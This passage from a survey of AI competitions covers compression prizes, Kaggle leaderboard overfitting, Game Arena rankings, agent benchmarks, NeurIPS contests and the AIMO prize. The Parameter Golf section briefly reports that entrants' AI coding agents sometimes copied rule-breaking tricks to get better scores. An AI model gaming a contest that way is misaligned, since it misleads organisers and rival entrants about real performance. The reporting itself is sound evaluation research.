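| fx2-cmix, the 2024 prize winner | about 110 | 111 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 83 | 140,083 |

A small language model can lose to the prize winner even when its parameters are left out of the compressed size. The large model easily beats the winner by that measure, but it loses to every other compressor in the comparison once its parameters are included. The gap has since narrowed. Tsai (2026) compressed enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, including the model and without further training, which is better than xz but still far behind the prize record. Cost is another obstacle, and Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, judge language models impractical for everyday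 compression.

A model may also have seen Wikipedia during training, in which case part of its score reflects memorisation. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, tested for this by compressing a document published after the training data of the compressor's small language model ended. The compressor needed only 0.723 bits per byte. Memorised text cannot explain this result, though one document is a small sample and may have been easier to compress than Wikipedia.

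*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that compression tracks ability. The study compared how well about 30 public language models compressed recent web text, code and mathematics papers with their average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each area the relationship was nearly linear. Models that used fewer bits per character scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.95. This supports Hutter's link between prediction and ability, at least among language models, but not his way of scoring, because the study didn't count the models' parameters as part of the compressed size. The result also doesn't extend to programs like fx2-cmix, which compress well but can do little else.

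### Noise, size and hardware

One objection to the prize is that lossless compression must use bits to encode arbitrary details, such as typing errors or an author's choice of "big" over "large", which even a reader who understood the text could not always predict. Hutter replies that every contestant must encode the same details, that errors in the file are rare, and that some of them follow patterns worth learning. This answers the objection as it applies to ranking contestants, but the noise still makes improvements look smaller than they are. If 75 MB of the compressed file is irreducible, which matches Shannon's lower estimate, the current record can shrink by only another 36 MB. A 1% reduction in the total size would then be about 3% of the reduction still possible.

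Whether the program's size should count toward the total is harder to settle. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website gwern.net, praises this rule for making memorisation pointless, since stored answers take up as much space in the program as in the archive. But the rule equally penalises general knowledge that would be useful on other texts. The essay calculates that adding a terabyte to a model to save 0.01 bits per byte reduces the total size only if there is more than about 800 TB of text to compress. The record for enwik9 is 111 MB including the program, so a stored model with more than about 55 million parameters, at two bytes each, would exceed it even if the model predicted every character perfectly.

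Hutter answers that a large network can start almost empty and learn from the file as it goes. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, shows that this works. The program's network has 163 million parameters, which would take up 326 MB at two bytes each, but the program stores only a 4.33 MB starting point. The network learns the rest while compressing, and the decompressor repeats the same training. The total, including everything needed for decompression, is 105,388,353 bytes, about 5% below the 2024 prize record.

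That placed tufazip second on Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors, which combine neural networks with other predictors, could beat it. But tufazip needs two NVIDIA B200 graphics processors for about a week to compress the file and about another week to decompress it, so it could not enter the Hutter Prize. The prize counts the size of the program, which keeps out large pretrained models, and its hardware limits also exclude a network that beats the record even with its own size counted.

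Some contests cap the size of a trained model instead of adding it to the score. The gwern.net essay proposes dropping the size penalty and asking systems to predict future changes to Wikipedia within a fixed compute limit. Contestants could not store the answers in advance because the changes would not exist yet, and models could use anything they had learned elsewhere. The score would reward knowledge acquired before the contest, regardless of the resources used to acquire it, which Hutter's rules deliberately exclude.

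## Kaggle, from data-science contests to tests of frontier models

Netflix and Marcus Hutter each built a contest around a single problem. In April 2010, the year after the Netflix Prize ended, Anthony Goldbloom founded Kaggle to run such contests for any organisation with data and a problem to solve. For example, the insurer Allstate wanted to predict which policy a customer would buy, and the French retailer Cdiscount wanted to sort product photographs by category. The sponsor supplied the data and prize money, and Kaggle handled the entries, scoring and leaderboard. Google bought the company in 2017, according to Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena* (2025). By May 2024 Kaggle had 5,673 completed contests, according to *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents that OpenAI built from old Kaggle contests.

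Few entrants win money, so Kaggle also awards points and medals. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 5% get a silver medal or better, and the next 5% get bronze. Users rise in a site-wide ranking as they collect these awards across contests.

In Kaggle's early contests, teams submitted files of predictions. Kaggle later added code contests, in which teams submit a notebook (a document containing code) for Kaggle to run. This keeps people from reading the test questions and can stop a team from adapting its system to patterns in the unlabelled test data. It also gives the organiser a program to run again on new data. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, ARC Prize and the K Prize (a coding contest) have all used this format on Kaggle.

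### Climbing the leaderboard by chance

Notebooks do not stop teams from learning from their public scores. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, shows how much a team with no skill could raise its public score. For example, if the public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a team submits 500 files of random guesses, each file gets about 50% right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The team then discards the files that scored below 50% and combines the rest by majority vote on each question.

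The files it keeps are right about 50.6% of the time on average. Combining 250 of them by vote produces a file that gets about 58% of the public questions right, while choosing the best of the 500 files would give about 52.4%. On the private questions, the combined file is right only half the time.

Kaggle slows this attack by limiting how often a team can submit. At five submissions a day, 500 would take 100 days. But Kaggle's scores were precise to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt studied them, so each submission revealed a little about the hidden answers.

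They proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. The organiser first chooses a margin, such as one percentage point. When a submission arrives, the Ladder calculates its error on the public data and compares this with the last error it reported to the team. If the new error is lower by more than the margin, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports it. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. In this example the margin is one point:

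| Submission | Actual public error | Error needed for a new score | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.4% | below 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.2% | below 28% | 27% |

The team never learns that its second submission was slightly better than its first, so it cannot build on a difference that may be due to luck. Each new reported score is at least one point lower than the last, so the score can improve at most about 100 times, however many files the team submits.

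This limit makes it possible to bound the error in the reported score. With k submissions and n public questions, the attack on an ordinary leaderboard can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). The Ladder's worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attack's error by ten and the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than the square root of log(k)/n, so a somewhat better method may be possible.

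A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, because one point may be easy to gain early in a contest and impossible near the end. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a version that sets the margin from the data. It compares a new submission with the team's previous best on each question and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If exactly one of the two is right on 5% of 3,600 questions, the required improvement is about 0.37 points.

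The Ladder can still fail if one person runs many accounts, which contest rules usually forbid. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt tested their method, the Ladder, on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, with a few neighbouring places swapped in the top ten. This showed that using the Ladder would do little harm, but it didn't show that the method was needed, because the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

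### Overfitting in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores of every submission to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Public scores that were consistently higher than private ones would suggest overfitting.

The researchers found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, private scores rose almost exactly in line with public ones. The researchers then looked at the top 10% of submissions, whose creators had the most opportunity to adapt them to the leaderboard. In the four busiest contests, the largest systematic gap between public and private scores was about one percentage point. Public scores were slightly higher than private scores in the Allstate contest, but lower in a speech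 recognition contest.

A more sensitive test did find irregularities. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. But the test assumes that each submission has its own random division of the data, although they all share one. It can also detect trivial differences, because some of these contests had hundreds of thousands of test examples.

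Five of the 34 contests had large average gaps, and all five had unusual test data. One did not split its data at random. The other four had test sets that were effectively very small, including one with 90 public examples and another with about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. The mathematical olympiad contest that NVIDIA won had 110 problems, so the reassuring result from the other 29 contests does not extend to contests of that kind.

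The finding is also less certain for the other 86 contests, which used different scoring rules. Kaggle had released only total scores for these contests, so the researchers could not calculate how much variation to expect from chance. They did not study regression contests, in which entrants predict a quantity such as a price.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the lack of overfitting. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest system clearly beats its previous best is already following the Ladder's rule. The random-guess attack works by using every small difference in score, and someone with a real idea for improving a model has better uses for a submission.

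Even accurate scores may not produce a meaningful ranking. When many teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences can move them many places between the public and private rankings. In the photograph contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leading public submission with each of the next nine. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish it from only two. A Kaggle score may therefore be a good estimate of how well a system can do that task, even when the difference between first and fifth place is mostly luck.

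### Benchmarks from researchers and users

In a traditional Kaggle contest, people build or adapt a model for the task. In 2025 Kaggle also began using benchmarks to rank models that AI companies had already trained. Research groups supplied the first of these benchmarks, including Meta's MultiLoKo, which tests knowledge in many languages, and Google's FACTS, which tests factual accuracy. For FACTS, Kaggle keeps some of the questions private and runs the models itself.

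Kaggle opened Community Benchmarks to the public in January 2026, with the post *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026). Users write the tasks and choose the models. Kaggle gives them free access, up to a quota, to models from companies such as Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and it saves the outputs so that others can check them. By June users had written more than 10,000 tasks, according to *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* (Kang and Wang, 2026). A user can now describe a test in plain language and have a coding agent write it. Each benchmark has its own ranking, so the programme has no single winner.

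Community benchmarks can cover specialised work that a large laboratory would never think to examine. A shared harness also helps, because an agent's results can depend heavily on the test's settings, as *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) explains. But these benchmarks lack the protection that fresh questions give a contest. Sculley and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that most community tasks leak the first time anyone runs a company's model on them.

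### Game Arena

Games partly avoid this problem, because the players create new positions as they go and the rules determine who wins. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play each other. The organisers choose the models, write the software that connects them to the games, and run the matches. They access the models through the same public interfaces as paying customers, with each company's default settings. The companies do not have to submit an entry or publish any code, so Game Arena can rank the frontier models that rarely appear in prize competitions.

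*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three games. In chess, a model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets three more attempts, and it loses the game if they all fail. Each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour.

Luck matters much more in poker, so each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. The organisers deal every sequence of cards twice and swap the players' seats the second time, so both models get the same cards. The third game is Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote to identify two secret enemies among them.

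The table gives results for some of the models available in February 2026. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which only the differences between ratings matter. Poker results are average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

| Model | Company | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1325 | −15.2 |
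| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 236 | +17.6 |

The best chess player lost money at poker and one of the weakest chess players made a profit, so neither game alone would be a good measure of general strategic ability.

By November Game Arena had ten games and 39 models. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combine the results into one rating per model, with equal weight for each game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 313. If the gap between two models is d points, the stronger one's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

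1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over the second-place model therefore gives it an expected score of about 59% against that model. Against the lowest-rated model, rated at 78 points, its expected score would be about 88%. The difference between second and third place is within the margin of error.

These 147,015 matches cost $1.438 million at the companies' published prices, and poker accounted for 72.5% of that. Giving every pair a full quota of matches would have cost $3.807 million. To save money, the organisers reduce a pair's quota as they become more confident about which model is stronger. The quota stays the same at up to 95% confidence, then falls to 78% of the original at 98% and to 49% at 99%. Plomecka and colleagues tested this rule on an earlier chess tournament with a complete set of 6,120 games. The rule needed only 1,462 of them and identified the same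 top five models every time. They have not repeated this check with real matches in the other nine games.

The ratings are relative to the other models in the pool. When Game Arena opened, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged that a specialised chess program such as Stockfish would beat every frontier model, so the top-ranked model in chess was not the best computer chess player.

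### Google as owner and competitor

Google owns the platform, helps choose the games and makes the models that hold the top two places. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) called the platform independent while reporting that Gemini models led in chess and Werewolf. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, and all the researchers who produced the November ranking work for Google DeepMind or Kaggle.

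Google publishes the code for the games and for the harnesses, so outsiders can look for rules or prompts that favour one model. The organisers also release records of the matches. They base the rankings on many matches between pairs of models, because the result of a knockout tournament depends too much on the draw and on a few games. The rules of each game decide the winner, so nobody at Google has to judge the quality of an answer.

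The results also count against simple favouritism. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition in August 2025, taking all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. GPT-5.2 later led the poker ranking, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten.

The choice of games is a more serious concern. Five of the ten are board games in which both players see everything, as in chess, so they make up half of the overall rating. A set with more games like poker might have a different leader. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, and at least four of the top five models remained in the top five each time, but this does not show what would happen with other games. Google's model developers might also hear about a new game before their rivals do, and publishing the code would not prevent that. The ranking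 would be more credible if an outside organisation chose the games and ran the matches.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can now score well enough to win Kaggle medals, which were designed for people. To build MLE-bench, OpenAI's researchers selected 75 finished Kaggle contests and classed 22 as low in complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. They gave each agent up to 24 hours per contest to write code, train models and produce an entry, then checked which medal its score would have earned on the original leaderboard. The best agent in 2024 earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. By March 2026, Dalpha's *Cobra Agent*, which runs on two of Google's Gemini models, had reached 79.1% overall and 62.2% in the high-complexity contests.

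This is a remarkable improvement, though a medal on MLE-bench is probably easier to win than a medal in a new contest. The agent's score is compared with those of teams that competed years ago with older tools. Many winners have since published their methods, which may be in the language model's training data. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret. In those cases, OpenAI's researchers made a new test set from the public data, so the comparison with the old leaderboard is only approximate.

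DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* compared two agents with the human entrants in three of its own contests. The table shows where each agent finished and, in brackets, where its best submission would have placed it.

| Contest | Entrants | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 573 | 51st (20th) | 20th (11th) |
| Predictions from a data table | 2,277 | 251st (251st) | 297th (297th) |
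| Audio | 37 | 33rd (19th) | 19th (12th) |

The agents beat about nine in ten entrants on images and tables but did much worse on audio. On two of the three tasks, DrivenData attributes the gap between the agents' final and best submissions to overfitting, which most human Kaggle entrants seem to avoid, though part of the gap is probably the winner's curse.

A person working with agents can do better than either result suggests. The task in Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company, and the winner used language-model agents to write and test code. In an account published by NVIDIA, the winner describes building 850 models and combining 150 of them in the final entry, an ensemble comparable in size to one that took the Netflix teams years to assemble.

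A high place in such a contest is now weaker evidence of a person's skill, because it also depends on the agent they used and how much computing they could afford. But medals will not become easier to win, because only a tenth of the teams in a large contest can get one. If most teams use the same agent, an entry that would have earned a medal in 2020 will finish in the middle of the rankings. Scores will also tend to be closer together, so more of the final order will depend on chance.

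## Conference competitions and language models on a small budget

Researchers also run AI competitions through academic conferences, where entrants compete mainly for recognition. NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, has had a competition track since 2017. Several conference contests have tested how much a language model can learn with little data or computing power.

### How NeurIPS chooses competitions

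For its 2026 competitions, NeurIPS asked organisers for proposals of up to eight pages, with a clear scientific question, freely available data and fair scoring rules. Reviewers rate each proposal from 1 to 6. NeurIPS tells them to check for leaked answers and ways to game the score, and to look for limits on computing or model size that give poorer groups a chance. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 competitions, on subjects from nuclear fusion to the growth of embryos. The organisers had until the end of October to run them, before presenting the results at workshops in December.

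The organisers must recruit entrants, run the evaluation and keep the conference informed. IJCNN's *Call For Competition Proposals* sets stricter written rules. It requires organisers to verify the top entries and write a final report, and bars them and the students they supervise from competing. NeurIPS offers organisers two ways to publish their analysis, one of which guarantees acceptance after a light review. These reports often describe what failed as well as who won.

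The prizes can be very small. One of the 2026 contests planned to award $500 for the best method in each track, but a sponsor had not yet confirmed the money when *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) was written.

### One model, one GPU, one day

The LLM Efficiency Challenge, a 2023 NeurIPS competition, gave entrants 24 hours to fine-tune a language model, or train an existing one further, on one graphics processor (GPU). One track used an NVIDIA A100 with 40 GB of memory, and the other used a cheaper 4090 with 24 GB.

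Entrants had to start from an approved open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The approved models listed in *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) range from BERT, a small 2018 model, to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, which were among the best open models of 2023. Teams could train on open data sets, but not on text generated by ChatGPT or GPT-4.

Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*, describe two rounds of tests. The organisers published the tasks for the open round at the start and kept those for the closed round secret until entries had closed. For each task they calculated a win rate w, which measures how often an entry beat the others, and combined the n win rates by a geometric mean:

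score = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

The closed round counted for two thirds of the final score. One low value pulls a geometric mean down sharply. An entry with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so it ranks below an entry with 0.6 on every task.

Entries also had time limits of 300 minutes for 600 open questions and 600 minutes for 5,000 closed ones, or about seven seconds per closed question. They scored zero on any question they did not reach, and about 30% of entries ran out of time.

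The winners mostly worked on their data. *Birbal* (2024) describes one winning entry, a model with seven billion parameters. The winning teams tested popular base models on the open tasks, then tried different mixtures of public data sets that resembled those tasks. None of the top teams wrote its own fine-tuning code. The second-placed team in the 4090 track used several specialised models and text-matching rules to choose which one to use.

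Running the entries turned out to be a large part of the organisers' work. More than half of the 225 submissions failed to build, mostly because teams had not specified which versions of software libraries they needed and newer versions broke their programs. Other programs depended on files that existed only on the entrant's computer. The organisers repaired many of these by hand and deleted private access keys that teams had sent by mistake. About a tenth of submissions ran out of memory.

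Scoring also had problems. The organisers lacked the hardware to run every entry on the full tests, so they cut the number of questions in the open round. One team reports in *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) that it fell from 7th of 33 in the open round to 11th of 17 in the closed one. It partly blames several scores that the system recorded as "NULL".

Open scores barely predicted closed scores. The correlation was −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track, and some entries did no better than chance on some of the closed tasks. Saroufim and colleagues think that teams had overfitted to the open tasks, or that the two rounds tested different skills. The correlation was probably also weaker because only teams with good open scores reached the closed round. The organisers retrained the top ten entries in each track within the limits, which is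 good evidence that the winners kept to the rules. Three members of a winning team also co-wrote the organisers' report.

### BabyLM and the words a child hears

BabyLM, which began in 2023, limits training text instead of hardware. Teams train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, based the limit on research showing that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up. Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 10,000 times the 100-million-word limit.

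The organisers want to know how children learn language from so little input. A model that learned grammar from a similar amount of text would help show which abilities a learner needs at the start. Small models are also cheap enough for researchers to test many designs and for university groups to take part.

The text only roughly matches what a child hears. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31% of it and speech directed at children made up 5%. By 2025, the share of child-directed speech had risen to 29%.

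In the main grammar test, BLiMP, the model has to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". GLUE covers tasks such as recognising paraphrases, on which the models score at chance without extra training. A third test, MSGS, examines what a model learns from ambiguous examples. For instance, it might be trained to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on a grammatical rule (whether there is an adjective) or a superficial one (whether the word "the" appears), so the test then uses "A big dog barked" to see which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

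ELC-BERT, built by a team of two, won both tracks in 2023. It learns by predicting hidden words from the words on either side, and each of its layers takes input from all the earlier ones.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller track | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
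| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's total was 0.03 higher than Llama 2's, but the lead comes entirely from MSGS, which had a weight of 20% and so contributed 0.2 × (0.47 − 0.26), or about 0.04. On the other tests together Llama 2 was slightly ahead, even though it answered GLUE without the extra training. The result is therefore poor evidence that ELC-BERT is the better language model, though it is good evidence that a model can learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from 100 million words.

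ELC-BERT's training was also very unlike a child's learning. It went through the 100 million words more than 450 times, and through the smaller track's text more than 2,000 times. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried a more childlike method, training on easy material before hard, but it rarely helped.

GPT-BERT won in 2024 by combining the hidden-word task with ordinary next-word prediction. That year the organisers found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, so from 2025 they limited how many words a model could train on, counting repeats. The limit was one billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, which usually means ten passes through the text.

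The organisers also added tests of how closely a model resembles people. One compares the words to which a model assigns low probability with the words people read slowly, and another compares the order in which models and children learn words. A third tests how a model forms nouns from invented adjectives, such as whether it turns "cormasive" into "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 winners with baselines that the organisers trained, including several versions of GPT-BERT.

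| Track and test | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million words, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million words, human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |

Simple Diffusion uses a method from image generators, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict. CLASS-IT adds training on instructions, while MoEP divides the work among specialised parts of the network. In the larger track, neither winner beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's design. Five of the six GPT-BERT results on the language tasks were higher than Simple Diffusion's, so the outcome did not depend on one lucky baseline. Only four teams took part in that track, so winning it is weak evidence about the limits of the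 field.

The 2026 edition added a track in which teams divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers also let entrants in the English tracks use images or feedback from a larger "teacher" model, whose text counts toward the word limit (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They also removed toxic material from the training text after researchers found more of it there than in the data for larger models. As in earlier years, they revealed one test shortly before the deadline, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) identifies as the English part of Global PIQA.

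A separate Chinese contest drew 18 teams in 2026. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that RepDuet won the prize for modelling human cognition with 33.96 points, although it scored zero in the other two categories and came 17th overall. The team in ninth place scored only 0.29 points less for cognition, with 33.67.

### Limiting data or computation

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

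C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. BabyLM limits D but not N. The organisers' larger GPT-BERT baseline in 2025 had about 120 million parameters and read about 1.6 billion tokens, which gives roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A model ten times larger would need ten times as many and could still enter. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM as a benchmark partly because it leaves computation free.

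Gul and colleagues considered limiting computation but decided against it. They think a child's brain probably performs at least as much computation as any entry, and they worried that having to count operations would discourage people from entering. Under the current rule, a rich team can still run more trial versions, but others can afford to reproduce its final recipe. In 2025, computation and score were only weakly linked in the two main tracks, which suggests that the cap on how much text a model processes in training helped.

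The LLM Efficiency Challenge limited the computation teams used during the contest, but not the computation already used to train their base models. At its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, an A100 can perform about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. By the formula above, training the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10²², or more than 3,000 times as many. A good score therefore showed that a team could adapt a strong model for about $20 of rented computing, not that anyone could build one for that price.

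### Parameter Golf

A Mintlify-hosted copy of OpenAI's contest documentation lists two other contests. NanoGPT Speedrun rewards the shortest time to reach a set level of accuracy, and NanoGPT Slowrun rewards the best accuracy from a fixed amount of data.

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants built models to predict unseen web text, scored in bits per byte. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 MB, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Unlike in the Hutter Prize, an entry's size did not affect its score as long as it stayed under the limit.

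At two bytes per parameter, 16 MB holds eight million parameters. At six bits, it holds about 21 million. Many teams therefore worked on storing each number less precisely without losing much accuracy. Others reused the same layers several times. One entry kept learning during the test by training on each passage after its predictions were scored. OpenAI allowed this because the model never trained on text before predicting it.

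OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. OpenAI reproduced every record on the main leaderboard. In a separate track for experimental ideas, the best entry reached 1.12 bits per byte, about 8% below the simple baseline's 1.22. OpenAI also used the contest to find potential recruits. The cloud company Runpod provided $1 million of computing.

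Most entrants used AI coding agents, which made it easier to take part but harder to judge the results. Many submissions were small changes to the leading entry, so a record could owe as much to dozens of earlier entries as to the entrant's own ideas. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other entrants' agents sometimes copied the trick. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, so OpenAI built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review.

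### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Teams in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, one of the 16 NeurIPS competitions of 2026, can apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200 GPUs, compared with 24 hours on one GPU in the 2023 contest. Even at $1 an hour, the price Saroufim and colleagues quote for the older A100, 10,000 hours would be worth $10,000, or 20 times the proposed prize.

Entrants study strong models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) and try to tell whether a correct answer came from reliable reasoning. They receive problems that a model has solved, each with a type of change, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. In one geometry problem, for example, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer with a short program. A model that relied on a shortcut may solve the original but fail on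 the variants.

Štefánik and colleagues planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for the test. With at least eight models, this gives at least 240 test cases. If the cases were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 3 points. But they share the same 30 problems, and if the models tended to succeed or fail on the same ones, the error could be as high as 8 points. A small lead could then easily be due to chance.

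Entries run offline on eight GPUs, with up to an hour per problem. Random guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on a sample of the data, a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity reached 58%, and one based on the model's confidence as it wrote its solution reached 69%. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points. Entrants may use output probabilities as well as internal activity, so a team could win by measuring confidence without learning how the model reasons.

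The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page set a deadline of 25 October for entries and scheduled the results workshop for 11 December.

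## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The models in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge come from a much larger contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. The trading firm XTX Markets launched it in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* allocates $5 million to a grand prize for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The other $5 million is for progress prizes.

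AIMO has held three rounds of progress prizes on Kaggle. Although the problems got harder each time, the winning score rose from 29 out of 50 in 2024 to 34 in 2025, and the top leaderboard score in April 2026 was 46. An open NVIDIA system then scored enough points for a gold medal at the 2026 IMO, but that did not automatically win it the $5 million prize.

### Answers and proofs

IMO contestants get six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and must write out a full solution to each. Graders give each solution up to 7 points, for a maximum score of 42. The progress prizes use a simpler test, in which the answer to every problem is a whole number. Kaggle runs each entry offline on new problems and compares its answers with the correct ones. In the third round, answers could be anything from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess had a one in 100,000 chance of being right.

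Checking only the final number makes scoring quick and objective, but a correct number doesn't show that the system can justify it. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to cover a 2-by-10 board with dominoes. A program can count the ways for boards with one to five columns and get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two, and continuing the pattern to ten columns gives 89. That answer is correct and would earn full credit on Kaggle. An IMO grader would also want to know why the pattern continues. It does because every covering ends with either one upright domino or two flat ones, which leaves a board one or two columns shorter.

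Patterns like this can fail. If we place points around a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. A system that guesses from the pattern would answer 32 and lose the mark. Checking the answer exposes this wrong guess, but it doesn't show whether a system proved the domino result or guessed it correctly.

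Many olympiad problems ask only for a proof, so they have no number to check. Answer checking can also be too harsh. A system gets nothing for a nearly complete solution with an arithmetic slip at the end, while an IMO grader would give it partial credit. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) cites several evaluations in which language models did much worse at writing proofs than at giving final answers. Models have improved a lot since then, but a high score on a progress prize is still weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same percentage at the IMO.

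### Numina and majority voting

The first round ran from April to June 2024 with a prize pool of $1.048 million. Under AIMO Prize's rules, the top five teams could share $253,952. The remaining $794,000 or so would go to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards, or roll over to the next year if no team did. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

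Numina, a French non-profit, won the first Progress Prize with 29 correct answers. It received $131,072 and finished ahead of more than 1,100 other teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Entrants could use open models released before the contest, and Kaggle gave each entry up to nine hours on two T4 GPUs or one P100, which were already fairly old.

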